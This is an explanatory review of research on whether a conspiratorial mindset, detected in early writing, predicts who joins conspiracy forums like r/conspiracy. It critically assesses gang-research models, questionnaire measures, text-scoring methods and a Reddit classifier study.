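# Does an early conspiratorial mindset predict who joins extreme communities, and could it identify chatbot users at risk?

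## What is the claim, and what do selection and socialisation mean?

People who take part in online conspiracy forums differ, on average, from people who do not. This could be because people who already differ choose to join (selection), or because the community changes the people who take part in it (socialisation). Researchers have argued over the same two explanations for teenage friendships and street gangs, because members observed at a single point in time look much the same whichever explanation is right.

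Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) argued for selection in *Among Us*. In their June 2025 abstract, they reported that people who go on to comment in r/conspiracy, the largest conspiracy forum on Reddit, already write differently from other users years before their first comment there. They concluded that these people bring a conspiratorial mindset with them and that the community does not radicalise them. In a revised version published in July 2026, they claimed more cautiously that self-selection explains part of why people first engage with the forum, and said that the data cannot establish causation.

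The question matters to companies that run chatbots. If people are already inclined towards conspiratorial thinking when they arrive, their early writing might be enough to identify them before they type anything alarming, and their first weeks of chat logs would show fairly well what they were like before using the product. If exposure is the main cause, early text is much less useful, and the chatbot is one of the things that might have changed the user.

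### Mindset, belief and action

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret work of a powerful, malevolent group. Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019), in *Pathways to conspiracy*, an earlier study of the same forum, use nearly the same definition. This definition leaves open whether the explanation is true and whether the believer is unreasonable. Klein and colleagues give the example of the theory that someone engineered HIV to decimate African-American communities. This theory appears to be more popular among people who know about the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, a real case of medical abuse.

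A conspiratorial mindset is a general readiness to explain events by hidden plots. Psychologists also call it conspiracy mentality. It is different from belief in any one theory: a person can be certain that a particular assassination was a plot and take the rest of the news at face value. The idea draws on the observation that people who endorse one conspiracy theory are more likely to endorse others. If the mindset colours how a person sees everything, it might show in what they write about cooking or films as well as in what they write about politics, and this is the hypothesis that Corso and colleagues set out to test. (They say plainly that they cannot prove their users have such a mindset. Psychologists normally measure it with questionnaires, whereas Corso and colleagues counted words.)

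An extreme community is an online group organised around extremist or conspiratorial beliefs. This definition can include anything from a white-supremacist message board to a forum where people argue about UFOs, and researchers differ on which groups they count. Radicalisation can be cognitive, meaning movement toward extremist beliefs, or behavioural, meaning movement toward extremist action. A person can move far toward extremist beliefs without moving toward extremist action at all.

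Commenting in a conspiracy forum, holding extremist beliefs and committing violence are three different outcomes, and a study that predicts one has not shown that it can predict the others. Corso and colleagues count anyone who has commented even once in r/conspiracy as a "conspiracy-engaged user", a label that describes behaviour rather than belief. Some commenters come to argue or provoke. But when Klein and colleagues read the posts of 100 users from their own r/conspiracy group, they found at most 9 who were consistently sceptical or unserious, which suggests that most regular commenters take the subject seriously. Even so, taking conspiracy theories seriously is not the same as extremism, since a person can believe that the moon landings were faked without wishing anyone harm.

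Many people also agree with a conspiracy theory when a pollster asks but never discuss one online, and many others read a forum for years without posting. More than 980,000 users had commented in r/conspiracy by the end of 2023, so if even one in a thousand of them committed a violent attack, there would be more than 980 attackers from that forum alone.

### Three models, borrowed from research on gangs

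The vocabulary of selection and socialisation draws heavily on research on teenagers. In 1978 the sociologist Denise Kandel published a study of friendships in high schools. Students named their best friends, and because nearly everyone in the schools took part, she could directly compare both members of each pair on marijuana use, misbehaviour, educational plans and political leanings. She later checked the friendships again. *Homophily*, a chapter in an online textbook, reports that pairs who were alike in drug use, misbehaviour and educational plans tended to stay friends, while pairs who differed widely tended to split up. New best friends were more alike on these measures than the old ones had been. The pattern was weaker for political leanings.

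That is selection, and it affects which friendships end as well as which ones form. If people who fit in badly drift away, the remaining members will look more and more alike even though nobody has changed. A researcher who compared a forum's veterans with its newcomers could mistake this for socialisation. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time.

Criminologists took up the problem for street gangs, whose members commit far more crime than other young people. Thornberry, Krohn and colleagues (1993), in *Role of Juvenile Gangs in Facilitating Delinquent Behavior*, compared three explanations, using a study that followed boys in Rochester, New York:

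- **Selection**, or the "kind of person" model. Gangs attract or recruit adolescents who are already prone to crime and who would offend at the same rate without the gang.
- **Facilitation**, or the "kind of group" model. Members start out no more prone to crime than anyone else, and the gang's norms and group dynamics raise their offending while they belong. This is the gang researchers' counterpart to socialisation.
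- **Enhancement**, which combines the two. Adolescents who already offend are likelier to join, and they offend more once they have.

The models are useful because they imply different patterns over time. Krohn and Thornberry, in *Longitudinal Perspectives on Adolescent Street Gangs*, spell these out for delinquency: under pure selection, members offend more than non-members before, during and after membership, while under pure facilitation they do so only during it. Swap delinquency for conspiratorial or extremist language, and compare each member with similar people who never join, and the predictions look like this:

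| Model | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already different | Still different, by about the same margin | Still different, by about the same margin |
| Facilitation | No different | Becomes different | Goes back to normal |
| Enhancement | Already different | The difference grows | The difference shrinks but does not vanish |

(Krohn and Thornberry give no separate prediction for enhancement after leaving. The entry here follows from adding the other two models together.)

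The first column is the relevant one for the claim about r/conspiracy. A difference before joining counts against pure facilitation, but it fits selection and enhancement equally well. Researchers can show that people were already different when they joined by looking at what they wrote beforehand, but to show that the community does not radicalise them, researchers must also look at what the same people wrote afterwards and find no further change. The June 2025 claim includes both statements, and early posts can support only the first.

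Krohn and Thornberry report figures from the Rochester study that illustrate this comparison. Among boys who would later join a gang, 23.1% owned a gun for protection, compared with 30.9% of current members and 13.2% of former members. For crimes involving guns, the figures were 2.6%, 13.6% and 0%. The gun crime figures are close to what pure facilitation would produce. The ownership figures fit it less clearly because the rise on joining is smaller.

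Two complications in the gang data probably apply to language as well. First, influence can outlast membership. In a Seattle study that Krohn and Thornberry review, violence returned to its earlier level when adolescents left the gang, but drug selling, which had risen when they joined, stayed high. Beliefs may well behave more like drug selling. Someone persuaded by a forum could keep writing like a member for years after leaving, and anyone who looked only at the "after leaving" column would mistake this for selection. Second, joining can be gradual. In Denver, offending had already begun to rise in the year before boys joined. Similarly, a Reddit user might read r/conspiracy for months before commenting, so their "before" posts would come after considerable exposure.

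Krohn and Thornberry concluded from the long-term studies of gangs that there is a minor selection effect, a major facilitation effect and no support for selection on its own. The best-fitting model also seems to depend on how committed the member is. In Rochester, Thornberry and colleagues found that facilitation was the best fit for boys who stayed in a gang for only one year, while enhancement was a slightly better fit for those who stayed for two or more.

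Some studies find a larger role for selection. In a preliminary draft of *The Effects of Joining and Leaving a Gang on Delinquent Offending*, Sweeten, Pyrooz and Piquero (2010) followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia. They compared those who joined gangs with similar offenders who did not, and found large selection effects and very little sign that joining or leaving changed offending. This may be largely because the comparison group was other serious offenders rather than ordinary schoolchildren. The wider literature also supports a role for selection, but less strongly. *Taking Stock of the Relationship Between Gang Membership and Offending*, a meta-analysis of 179 studies, found a weaker link between gangs and crime in studies that follow people forward in time and in those that control for other explanations, as one would expect if selection accounts for some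 of the raw association.

All of this concerns behaviour, but a mindset is closer to a personality trait. The nearest parallel is *Selection and facilitation* (Tostlebe, 2025), which used data from the same long-running project as Sweeten and colleagues. Tostlebe found that psychopathic traits both lead young people into gangs and grow once they are in. This is only one study, and of a quite different trait, but it shows that a trait can predict who joins a group and still change inside it.

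The analogy with gangs has limits. *Cut from the Same Cloth?* (2018), a comparison of domestic extremists with gang members in the United States, found that even extremists with gang ties were more like other extremists than like gang members, who tend to be much younger. Becker, Decker and colleagues, using interviews with 45 gang members and the life histories of 38 people who radicalised, found no single mechanism that explained entry into either kind of group. Gang models suggest good questions to ask of data on conspiracy forums, but the findings about gangs may not apply there.

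### Classifiers and how researchers score them

Corso and colleagues measure difference in language with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. Researchers describe each user with a set of numbers, such as how often the user swears or mentions death, and label each user by whether they commented in r/conspiracy. The program learns which combinations of numbers go with which label. The researchers then test it on users who were not among the examples, because a program can get every example right just by memorising them.

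The resulting score measures how easily two groups can be told apart, but not why they differ. If people who comment in r/conspiracy happened to be older than other Reddit users, a classifier could score well by detecting signs of age rather than a mindset.

Matched controls are one defence against this. They are comparison users whom researchers choose because they resemble the studied users in specified respects. Klein and colleagues paired each r/conspiracy user with someone who never posted there, but whose first Reddit post was in the same forum as that user's and within 24 hours of it. Matching controls only for what the researchers match on, so two people who first posted in a football forum on the same day may still differ in age, country and politics.

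Accuracy is the share of users whom the classifier puts in the correct group. It is easy to misread when one group is rare. If one user in a hundred comments in a conspiracy forum, a program that answers "no" for everybody is 99% accurate but finds none of those users. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing on a balanced sample, in which half the people have the property and half do not, so blind guessing scores 50%. Corso and colleagues report a median accuracy of 87% on balanced samples, which is well above chance. But fewer than half of Reddit users comment in r/conspiracy, and accuracy on a balanced sample does not show how many false alarms the same classifier would raise among ordinary users.

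Many classifiers give each person a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") for these classifiers, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two future forum members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other users score 0.6 and 0.1, the member has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.75.

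Accuracy for these same four people depends on the threshold. If everyone scoring above 0.5 counts as a future member, the classifier gets two of the four right. With a threshold of 0.3, it gets three right. The AUC is 0.75 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A company that wanted to act on such scores would still have to choose a threshold, which would determine how many future members it missed and how many other people it wrongly flagged.

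## Can a conspiratorial mindset be measured from what someone writes?

Psychologists can measure a conspiratorial mindset fairly reliably with questionnaires, but so far people's scores have mostly not matched what they wrote or shared. This matters for the claim about r/conspiracy because Corso and colleagues' word counts are evidence of a mindset only if they correlate with questionnaire scores.

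### Two questionnaires

Psychologists used to measure conspiracy belief by asking about famous theories, such as those about the death of Princess Diana. Such questions quickly become outdated and work poorly in other countries, since few people outside Britain know the theories about the 2005 London bombings. Two questionnaires published in 2013 avoid naming any real event. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire (CMQ), and *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Brotherton, French and Pickering, 2013) introduced the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale (GCBS). These became the two most used scales in the studies covered by the 2023 systematic review *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*.

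| | CMQ | GCBS |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5 | 15 |
| Sample statement | "there are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions" | "Evidence of alien contact is being concealed from the public" |
| Answers | 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain) | 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true) |
| Internal consistency | 0.84 in English and German, 0.72 in Turkish | 0.93 |
| Retest correlation | 0.84 after two weeks (133 people) | 0.89 after five weeks (42 people) |

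A person's score is the average of their answers. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures how consistently people answer the different statements, and the retest correlation compares the same people's scores on two occasions. A correlation, written r, is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Both questionnaires are reliable by these standards.

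These scales also seem to measure something more general than belief in a few familiar conspiracy theories. Bruder and colleagues found that CMQ scores correlated with belief in each of 33 specific theories, at 0.58 on average. Brotherton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between GCBS scores and belief in theories about the energy drink Red Bull. Psychologists had made up these theories for an earlier experiment, so participants could not have picked them up from a forum.

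Someone can score above the midpoint of the CMQ without endorsing a single conspiracy theory, as Sutton, Douglas and Trella (2024) point out in *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories*. English-speaking participants in Bruder and colleagues' study rated the statement that "politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions" 8.1 out of 10 on average, and many people who have never taken an interest in conspiracy theories would do the same. Mild suspicion is also common when measured on a different scale. In *Conspiratorial thinking in a 50-state survey of American adults*, which covered 123,781 people, 78.6% agreed with at least one of four generic conspiratorial ideas and 19.0% agreed with all four. Even a perfect detector of this kind of thinking would therefore pick out a large part of the population.

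### One mindset or many beliefs?

Measuring a conspiratorial mindset with a single score makes sense only if conspiracy beliefs reflect a single underlying trait. In 1994 the sociologist Ted Goertzel argued that they form a "monological belief system", in which each belief serves as evidence for the others. Someone convinced that the government lied about an assassination finds it easier to believe that it is lying about a vaccine, and to see conspiracies behind new events.

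There is good evidence that the beliefs go together. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, to belief in 11 theories about the pandemic. A single dimension accounted for most of what the answers had in common. But the correlations between individual theories ranged from 0.63 down to 0.11, so knowing that a person believed one theory was sometimes very little help in guessing whether they believed another. (The lowest figure is partly an artefact, because hardly anyone believed the theory in question.)

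A single score also doesn't fully capture Brotherton and colleagues' own results. Their data fitted a model with five related themes better than one with a single theme: crimes by governments, secret rulers of the world, hidden aliens, threats to health and liberty, and suppressed information. Some themes were almost interchangeable, but belief in hidden aliens and belief in suppressed information correlated at only 0.46. *Beyond "Monologicality"?* used interviews with believers to identify several types of conspiratorial worldview, and concluded that only some are monological.

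There probably is a general tendency toward conspiratorial thinking, but many people could still be suspicious about one subject and not others. A text score that works on people who distrust drug companies may not work on people who think the world has secret rulers.

Researchers also disagree about how the mindset relates to belief in conspiracy theories. Sutton and colleagues object that some papers define the mindset as the tendency to believe such theories while others treat it as the cause of that tendency, and it cannot be both. If it is just the tendency, saying that people believe conspiracy theories because of their mindset explains nothing. *On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* defends the concept, arguing that generic statements measure the mindset more purely than a list of specific theories does, because they are usually neither true nor false and have little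 ideological content.

Sutton and colleagues accept that the mindset might cause belief in particular theories, but they cite evidence that such belief also leads to a more conspiratorial outlook later. This makes it harder to treat early posts as evidence of selection, because a mindset that shows in those posts could itself come from earlier exposure, for instance to a video about vaccines.

### How much people's beliefs change

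Conspiracy beliefs are very stable over months and years, at least in general samples. Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders up to seven times at monthly intervals in 2021, asking about ten theories each time. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of all variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.91. The other 9% or so came from changes in people's scores over time, and some of that was measurement error. Each theory gained a few believers and lost a similar number.

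A conspiratorial mindset and belief in specific conspiracy theories are both stable over time, according to Bale's (2026) master's thesis, *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, which used 25 monthly surveys of 986 people. The mindset, measured with the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, was slightly less stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.93 for specific beliefs. Psychologists had expected the mindset to be more stable, because it is supposed to resemble a personality trait while theories come and go with the news. Stability therefore can't be used to tell the two apart, and early posts that look conspiratorial may reflect a few settled beliefs rather than a general mindset.

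These results favour selection in one respect. If most people's beliefs hardly change from year to year, most differences between forum members and other people are probably more than a few months old. But the surveys contain few of the people who matter most here. For every theory, well over half of Williams and colleagues' participants never agreed with it, and sceptics who stay sceptical push the ICC up. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs also varied more from month to month. Stability may also depend on the period. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 2016 US presidential campaign in which people's general conspiracy thinking scores in July and November correlated at only 0.56.

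### What goes with the mindset

If conspiratorial thinking were part of a recognisable personality, it might be possible to detect that personality in text instead. Psychologists have proposed many characteristics, including a preference for intuition over analysis, a habit of seeing patterns in noise, paranoia and feelings of powerlessness.

The correlations with paranoia are among the larger ones. Bruder and colleagues found that CMQ scores correlated with paranoid thinking at 0.45 among 119 British students and at 0.50 among 75 British employees. The correlation with schizotypy, a mild, non-clinical tendency towards suspicion, magical thinking and social anxiety, was 0.36 among the students. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so paranoid thinking accounts for only 25% of the differences in conspiracy mentality even among the employees,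 and schizotypy accounts for 13% among the students. The samples were small, so the true correlations could be noticeably higher or lower.

Broad personality traits are worse predictors of conspiracy belief. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs* (2019) pooled results on the "Big Five" traits, which include agreeableness and openness to experience, and found that none was significantly associated with conspiracy belief. Bale cites an earlier finding that education accounts for only about 5% of the variation in conspiracy belief.

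*Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) examined powerlessness in a much larger sample, using four yearly surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. People who felt less in control of their lives, or whose needs for belonging, meaning and self-esteem went unmet, tended to hold stronger conspiracy beliefs across the surveys. When a person's sense of control fell, their conspiracy belief tended to rise slightly afterwards.

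Measures of how people reason can do better. According to PsyPost's *Scientists identify delusion-like cognitive biases that predict conspiracy theory belief*, a group of biases that included jumping to conclusions and reading intention into events explained about 37% of the variation in conspiracy belief in one study. That is a lot for this field, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers also measured these biases directly, and someone inferring them from comments about films would have much less to go on. Text that sounds paranoid or powerless is a poor substitute for a measure of the mindset, because many people feel watched or powerless without suspecting a plot.

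### Three ways to score text

**LIWC** (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) uses a dictionary that assigns each word to one or more categories, such as anger or death. The program looks up every word in a text and reports the percentage that falls into each category. Corso and colleagues ran the 2022 version on each comment, kept 110 of its measures, and averaged them over all of a user's comments in a given forum. This averaging gives a three-word comment as much weight as a long one.

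**Empath**, which Klein and colleagues used, also counts words, but its developers built the categories differently. They started with a few seed words for each category and used a statistical model of a large body of text, including Reddit comments, to find words that appear in similar contexts. People then removed the words that didn't belong. Where the two programs' categories overlap, their scores correlate at 0.91, so the choice between them makes little difference.

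To see what counting words can and cannot do, take this invented sentence: "The government is not secretly poisoning our water; that is a myth." Suppose that a simple dictionary has three categories: authority, which includes "government"; secrecy, which includes "secretly"; and harm, which includes "poisoning". The sentence has 12 words and one match in each category, so it scores 8.3% on each and 25% overall. Here is the same dictionary applied to some variations:

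| Sentence | What the writer thinks | Words that match |
|---|---|---|
| The government is not secretly poisoning our water; that is a myth. | There is no plot | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| The government is secretly poisoning our water; that is not a myth. | There is a plot | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| My uncle says, "The government is secretly poisoning our water." He is wrong. | There is no plot | 3 of 13 (23%) |
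| Funny how the tap water tastes different since the election. | There may be a plot | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The first two sentences contain exactly the same words in a different order, so counting words cannot distinguish them. Adding a category for negation would not help, since "not" appears once in each. In the third sentence, the matching words are someone else's. Klein and colleagues partly addressed this problem by deleting lines that began with the symbol Reddit users put before quoted text, but that does not remove ordinary quotations or paraphrases. The fourth sentence hints at a plot without using any of the dictionary's words.

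The count does capture preoccupation. Someone who repeatedly mentions secrecy, governments and harm will score higher than someone who writes about bread, and over hundreds of comments, an occasional denial or quotation will matter little. But these errors do not average out for people who write mostly to debunk conspiracy theories, because nearly everything they write contains conspiracy theorists' vocabulary.

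**Embedding similarity** is an attempt to compare meanings instead of words. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then calculate how close a post is to a questionnaire statement. *Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 89 statements from 12 questionnaires about extremism and related traits, such as authoritarianism and willingness to use violence. Each post received 89 similarity scores, which stood in for its writer's answers, and the researchers reduced these to 11 underlying factors.

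This method can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the statement, but it can also give a post a high score just for being about the same subject, even if the writer disagrees with the statement. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to identify the psychological factors associated with conspiracy theory*, Kunst, Gundersen and colleagues (2024) compared two posts with the theory that vaccines are unsafe or a means of population control, with higher scores meaning a closer match. A post that linked Bill Gates to population control and asked whether the vaccine was a coincidence scored 0.615. A post that called vaccines "our shield" and warned readers against conspiracies scored 0.664.

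Lahnala and colleagues checked their factors for face validity by looking at whether the scores made sense for communities already known to be extreme. That is a reasonable start, but a debunker would probably score like an extremist too. To test this, researchers need to know what the writers believe.

### Do text scores match questionnaire answers?

Kunst and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. In it, 2,506 American users of Twitter (now X) completed the CMQ and other questionnaires and gave the researchers access to their accounts. The researchers collected 7.7 million of their posts, replies, reposts and likes from December 2019 to the end of 2021.

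They used embeddings only as a coarse filter, to discard items unrelated to six conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They then asked a language model, GPT-3.5, whether each remaining item supported the theory in question, to separate support from debunking. The model's answers agreed fairly well with those of three human raters. Even the most popular theory, that governments and politicians were deliberately spreading false information, had only 20,705 supporting items, about 0.3% of the total.

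CMQ scores did not predict support for any of the six theories. Kunst and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means that people with higher scores were no more or less likely to support the theory. The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.19 for each standard deviation on the CMQ, and none differed reliably from 1. The highest ratio was for a theory with only 153 supporting items, too few to say much about. Older people were clearly more likely to support five of the six theories, and people who had mistaken false headlines for real ones in the survey were clearly more likely to support three. All the predictors together explained between 7% and 22% of the variation in support.

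This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer the mindset from online behaviour, but it is less decisive than it looks, for several reasons:

- The statistical model also included denialism, which covers statements such as "I often disagree with conventional views about the world", and belief in false headlines. If these overlap with the CMQ, they may have absorbed its effect. The finding is that the CMQ added nothing detectable to them, which is weaker than finding no correlation.
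- Twitter was removing COVID-19 misinformation for much of the period, so the most outspoken posts may have disappeared before the researchers could collect them.
- Likes and reposts made up nearly three quarters of the data, and these are not the user's own words.
- The researchers looked for support for particular theories. Corso and colleagues are interested in something subtler, a manner of writing that persists when the subject is cooking.

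Kunst and colleagues suspect that the CMQ is partly to blame, since some of its statements may measure ordinary political distrust. This is plausible, and it would make the CMQ a doubtful standard for judging any text score. Even a classifier that agreed with it might be detecting distrust of politicians.

*Leave the worldview behind but keep the words* comes closer to testing the subtler idea. Across two studies, 385 people watched the apocalyptic thriller *Leave the World Behind* and wrote an essay about what it meant. A large language model rated how far each essay presented the public as the victim of lies that serve some group's harmful ends. The researchers had predicted that people with a stronger conspiratorial mindset would write more conspiratorial essays, but they found no association. According to PsyPost's *A conspiratorial mindset subtly reveals itself in the words people choose*,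 they suspected the questionnaire did not suit their Italian participants, so they used the GCBS with 100 new students and again found no association.

The researchers did find that people with higher questionnaire scores used more words connected with conspiracies, such as words about deception and government, even though their overall interpretations were no more conspiratorial. This is the best support in either study for Corso and colleagues' approach, because it suggests that counting words could detect something that reading the whole argument does not. The finding needs confirming because it came from an exploratory analysis, and when researchers test many features of language, some will correlate with the questionnaire scores by chance. The essay topic may also have hidden real differences, since a film about the collapse of society encourages everyone to write about conspiracies.

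Text can reveal other traits. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial language models rated people's Big Five traits from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. ("Zero-shot" means the models weren't trained on these participants' scores.) Their ratings matched the people's own questionnaire answers about as well as ratings by someone who knows the person usually do, or better. But people reveal far more about themselves when they talk freely about their lives than when they argue about a football match. They also have little reason to hide being talkative, whereas someone who distrusts institutions may well be more guarded.

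A stronger test of the mindset would use only people's own words. Researchers would build a text score to predict some participants' questionnaire answers, then report how well it correlates with the other participants' answers. They would separately check whether it misclassifies debunkers as believers. Kunst and colleagues already have much of the necessary data: CMQ scores for 2,506 people and about 2.1 million of their posts and replies.

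## What did the Reddit study behind the claim find?

Corso and colleagues found that people who comment in r/conspiracy write differently from other Reddit users, even in forums about food, films or science. A classifier could detect this difference about as well before their first comment in r/conspiracy as afterwards. The evidence for the difference is strong, but the evidence that it reflects a conspiratorial mindset is much weaker, because the most common signs were things like swearing and conversational filler, and because the comparison users may have posted less or joined Reddit later. The study doesn't show that the community leaves people unchanged, and the researchers dropped that claim when they revised the paper.

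### How the study worked

Corso and colleagues used Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit comments, and went through these steps:

1. They collected every archived comment in r/conspiracy from January 2008 to the end of 2023, about 25.7 million in all, and listed everyone who had written at least one.
2. They chose 22 of Reddit's largest mainstream forums, such as r/food, r/movies and r/science, and collected about 510 million comments from 2013 to 2023.
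3. They removed known bots, along with anyone who had written fewer than 20 comments in the forum in question.
4. They used LIWC to give each user one row of 110 numbers per forum, averaged over that user's comments there.
5. For each forum, they took all the users who had ever commented in r/conspiracy and drew an equal number at random from those who never had.
6. They trained a classifier on 80% of these users and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this five times, with a new draw of comparison users each time.

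(The comment counts that they list for the individual forums add up to about 665 million, not 510 million. They don't explain the gap, but it is unlikely to affect the results much.)

The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts users with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether swear words make up more than 1% of what they write, and the most common result becomes the prediction. The researchers used the classifier's accuracy to measure how distinguishable the two groups' language is, and say they were not trying to build the best possible classifier.

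Training a separate classifier for each forum was a good choice. The researchers found that people who had commented in r/conspiracy wrote 37% of the comments in r/news but only 7% of those in r/memes. A classifier trained on both forums together could do fairly well just by identifying who talks about the news. One trained only on r/food has to distinguish people by what they write about food. Some differences in subject remain, since someone in r/science who mostly comments on vaccine research will use more words about illness than someone who prefers astronomy.

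### How accurate the classifiers were

The researchers repeated the procedure on two other forums for comparison. r/AskReddit is a huge general forum where people answer each other's questions. r/MensRights is an ideological forum about issues such as custody disputes, with more than 300,000 subscribers. Like r/conspiracy, it has caused controversy, but Reddit has not closed it.

| Whom the classifier had to pick out | Median accuracy | Range across forums |
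|---|---|---|
| r/conspiracy commenters | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| r/MensRights commenters | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| r/AskReddit commenters | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.68 |
| r/conspiracy commenters, with one classifier for all 22 forums | 0.76 | not applicable |
| r/conspiracy commenters, with the training labels shuffled | 0.50 | not applicable |

All of these tests used balanced samples, so guessing would score 0.50. The result for shuffled labels shows that the accuracy did not come from chance patterns in the data. The researchers report p < 0.001 for this test, but by their own formula 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.0099. This error makes no practical difference because the accuracies are so far above 0.50. A second kind of model, TabPFN, gave similar results with only about 10,000 users per forum.

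The classifier was much worse at identifying r/MensRights commenters from their activity elsewhere on Reddit than it was at identifying r/conspiracy commenters. This is probably the most informative result, because r/MensRights is also a contentious forum. Something beyond taking part in a contentious forum seems to make r/conspiracy commenters stand out.

The signal that the classifiers detect varies between forums. The single classifier for all 22 forums was between 2.5 and 17 percentage points less accurate than the separate ones. Corso and colleagues conclude that these users adapt their language to each forum, as other research suggests people generally do. This makes sense, but it fits poorly with the idea that a mindset colours whatever a person writes, since one would expect such a mindset to leave a similar trace in r/food and r/books. The single classifier's accuracy of 0.76 shows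 that some of the signal is common to all the forums and a good deal of it is local.

The researchers also expected people who were more active in r/conspiracy to stand out more. They split the commenters into four groups: those with one comment there, those with 2 to 9, those with 10 to 99 and those with 100 or more. Accuracy was about the same for all four. This is important because most of the people in the study had little to do with the forum. Adding up the researchers' figures for the 22 forums, 26% of the r/conspiracy commenters had commented there exactly once and 65% fewer than ten times, while only 9% had commented at least 100 times. (People active in several forums count more than once in these shares.)

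We would expect similar accuracy for all four groups if a conspiratorial mindset is a fairly stable trait and even a single comment is a sign of it, but a single comment may be weak evidence. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied r/conspiracy around the time of Jeffrey Epstein's death, when the forum suddenly became much more visible. People who arrived at the height of the publicity took part for less time, and what they wrote stayed far in meaning from the forum's core discussions. Many of the one-comment users may also have come because of something in the news.

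If the classifier recognises passers-by in r/food as easily as people who have written hundreds of comments about conspiracies, it is probably detecting something other than how strongly people believe in conspiracies. That may be something both groups share, such as being argumentative or using Reddit a lot.

### Which words made the difference

To find out what the classifiers relied on, Corso and colleagues used SHAP, a method that works out how far each feature pushes a user's score up or down. Four features were among the strongest in at least 11 of the forums:

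- filler, such as "I mean", "wow" and "you know"
- swearing
- sexual words, a category that includes "gay" and words beginning with "pregnan"
- the average length of a comment

People who used more filler words and swore more were more likely to join r/conspiracy. Whether sexual words and longer comments predicted joining or not joining depended on the forum. Anger was a strong predictor of joining in between 4 and 10 forums. It stood out in a group of quiet hobby forums, including r/DIY, r/books and r/food, where most people express little anger. Words about anxiety, illness and death were strong predictors about as often as anger, but their direction varied.

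*Online conspiracy theories* (2026), a news item from Politecnico di Milano, where two of the researchers work, lists anger, anxiety, conflict, illness and death as frequent signals. That list sounds much more like a conspiratorial mindset than "wow" and "I mean" do. It leaves out filler, sexual words and comment length, and the news item omits the finding that in some forums, people who comment in r/conspiracy talk about death less than others do.

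One feature's name has also caused confusion. In a group of forums that includes r/science and r/news, the LIWC category "mental" was an important predictor, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reasoning and explanation. But according to the paper's appendix, the category covers mental health, with words such as "bipolar", "suicide" and "addiction". Using these words doesn't necessarily indicate more reasoning.

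Filler and swearing suggest informal writing, and plenty of people write informally without suspecting a plot. In the film essays in *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (Miani, Adornetti and colleagues, 2026), students with higher questionnaire scores instead used more sophisticated words and more complex sentences, as well as more words about deception and government. The contrast may partly reflect the setting, since an essay for course credit is more formal than a Reddit comment. But nobody has yet shown that people with high questionnaire scores use more filler or swear more on Reddit.

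Filler is a particularly odd feature because the researchers average its percentage across comments, giving each comment equal weight regardless of length. A reply that consists only of "wow" counts as 100% filler. If someone writes that once, along with 19 comments of 30 words that contain no filler, their average is 5%, although filler makes up only one of their 571 words. A high score may therefore mean only that a person sometimes posts one-word reactions.

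### Could posting habits explain the difference?

Corso and colleagues drew their comparison users at random from each forum, without matching them on how much they wrote or, as Klein and colleagues did, on when they started posting. Their findings could therefore have an explanation unrelated to conspiracies, a possibility they don't discuss.

If everyone on Reddit were equally interested in conspiracy theories and one comment in every 2,000 were posted at random in r/conspiracy, someone who writes 50 comments would have about a 2.5% chance of ever commenting there, while someone who writes 5,000 would have a 92% chance. The r/conspiracy commenters would mostly be heavy users, even though nobody had a special mindset. They would also tend to have older accounts, because someone who joined in 2013 has had ten more years to comment there than someone who joined in 2023.

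Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, analysed 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014, grouping users by the year they first posted. People who joined earlier wrote more and longer comments than those who joined later. Among people who joined in the same year, those who stayed longest wrote more but shorter comments than those who soon left. Comment length is one of the four most common strong features in the r/conspiracy classifiers, but its direction differs between forums. This could happen if some forums mostly attract older accounts and others attract newer ones.

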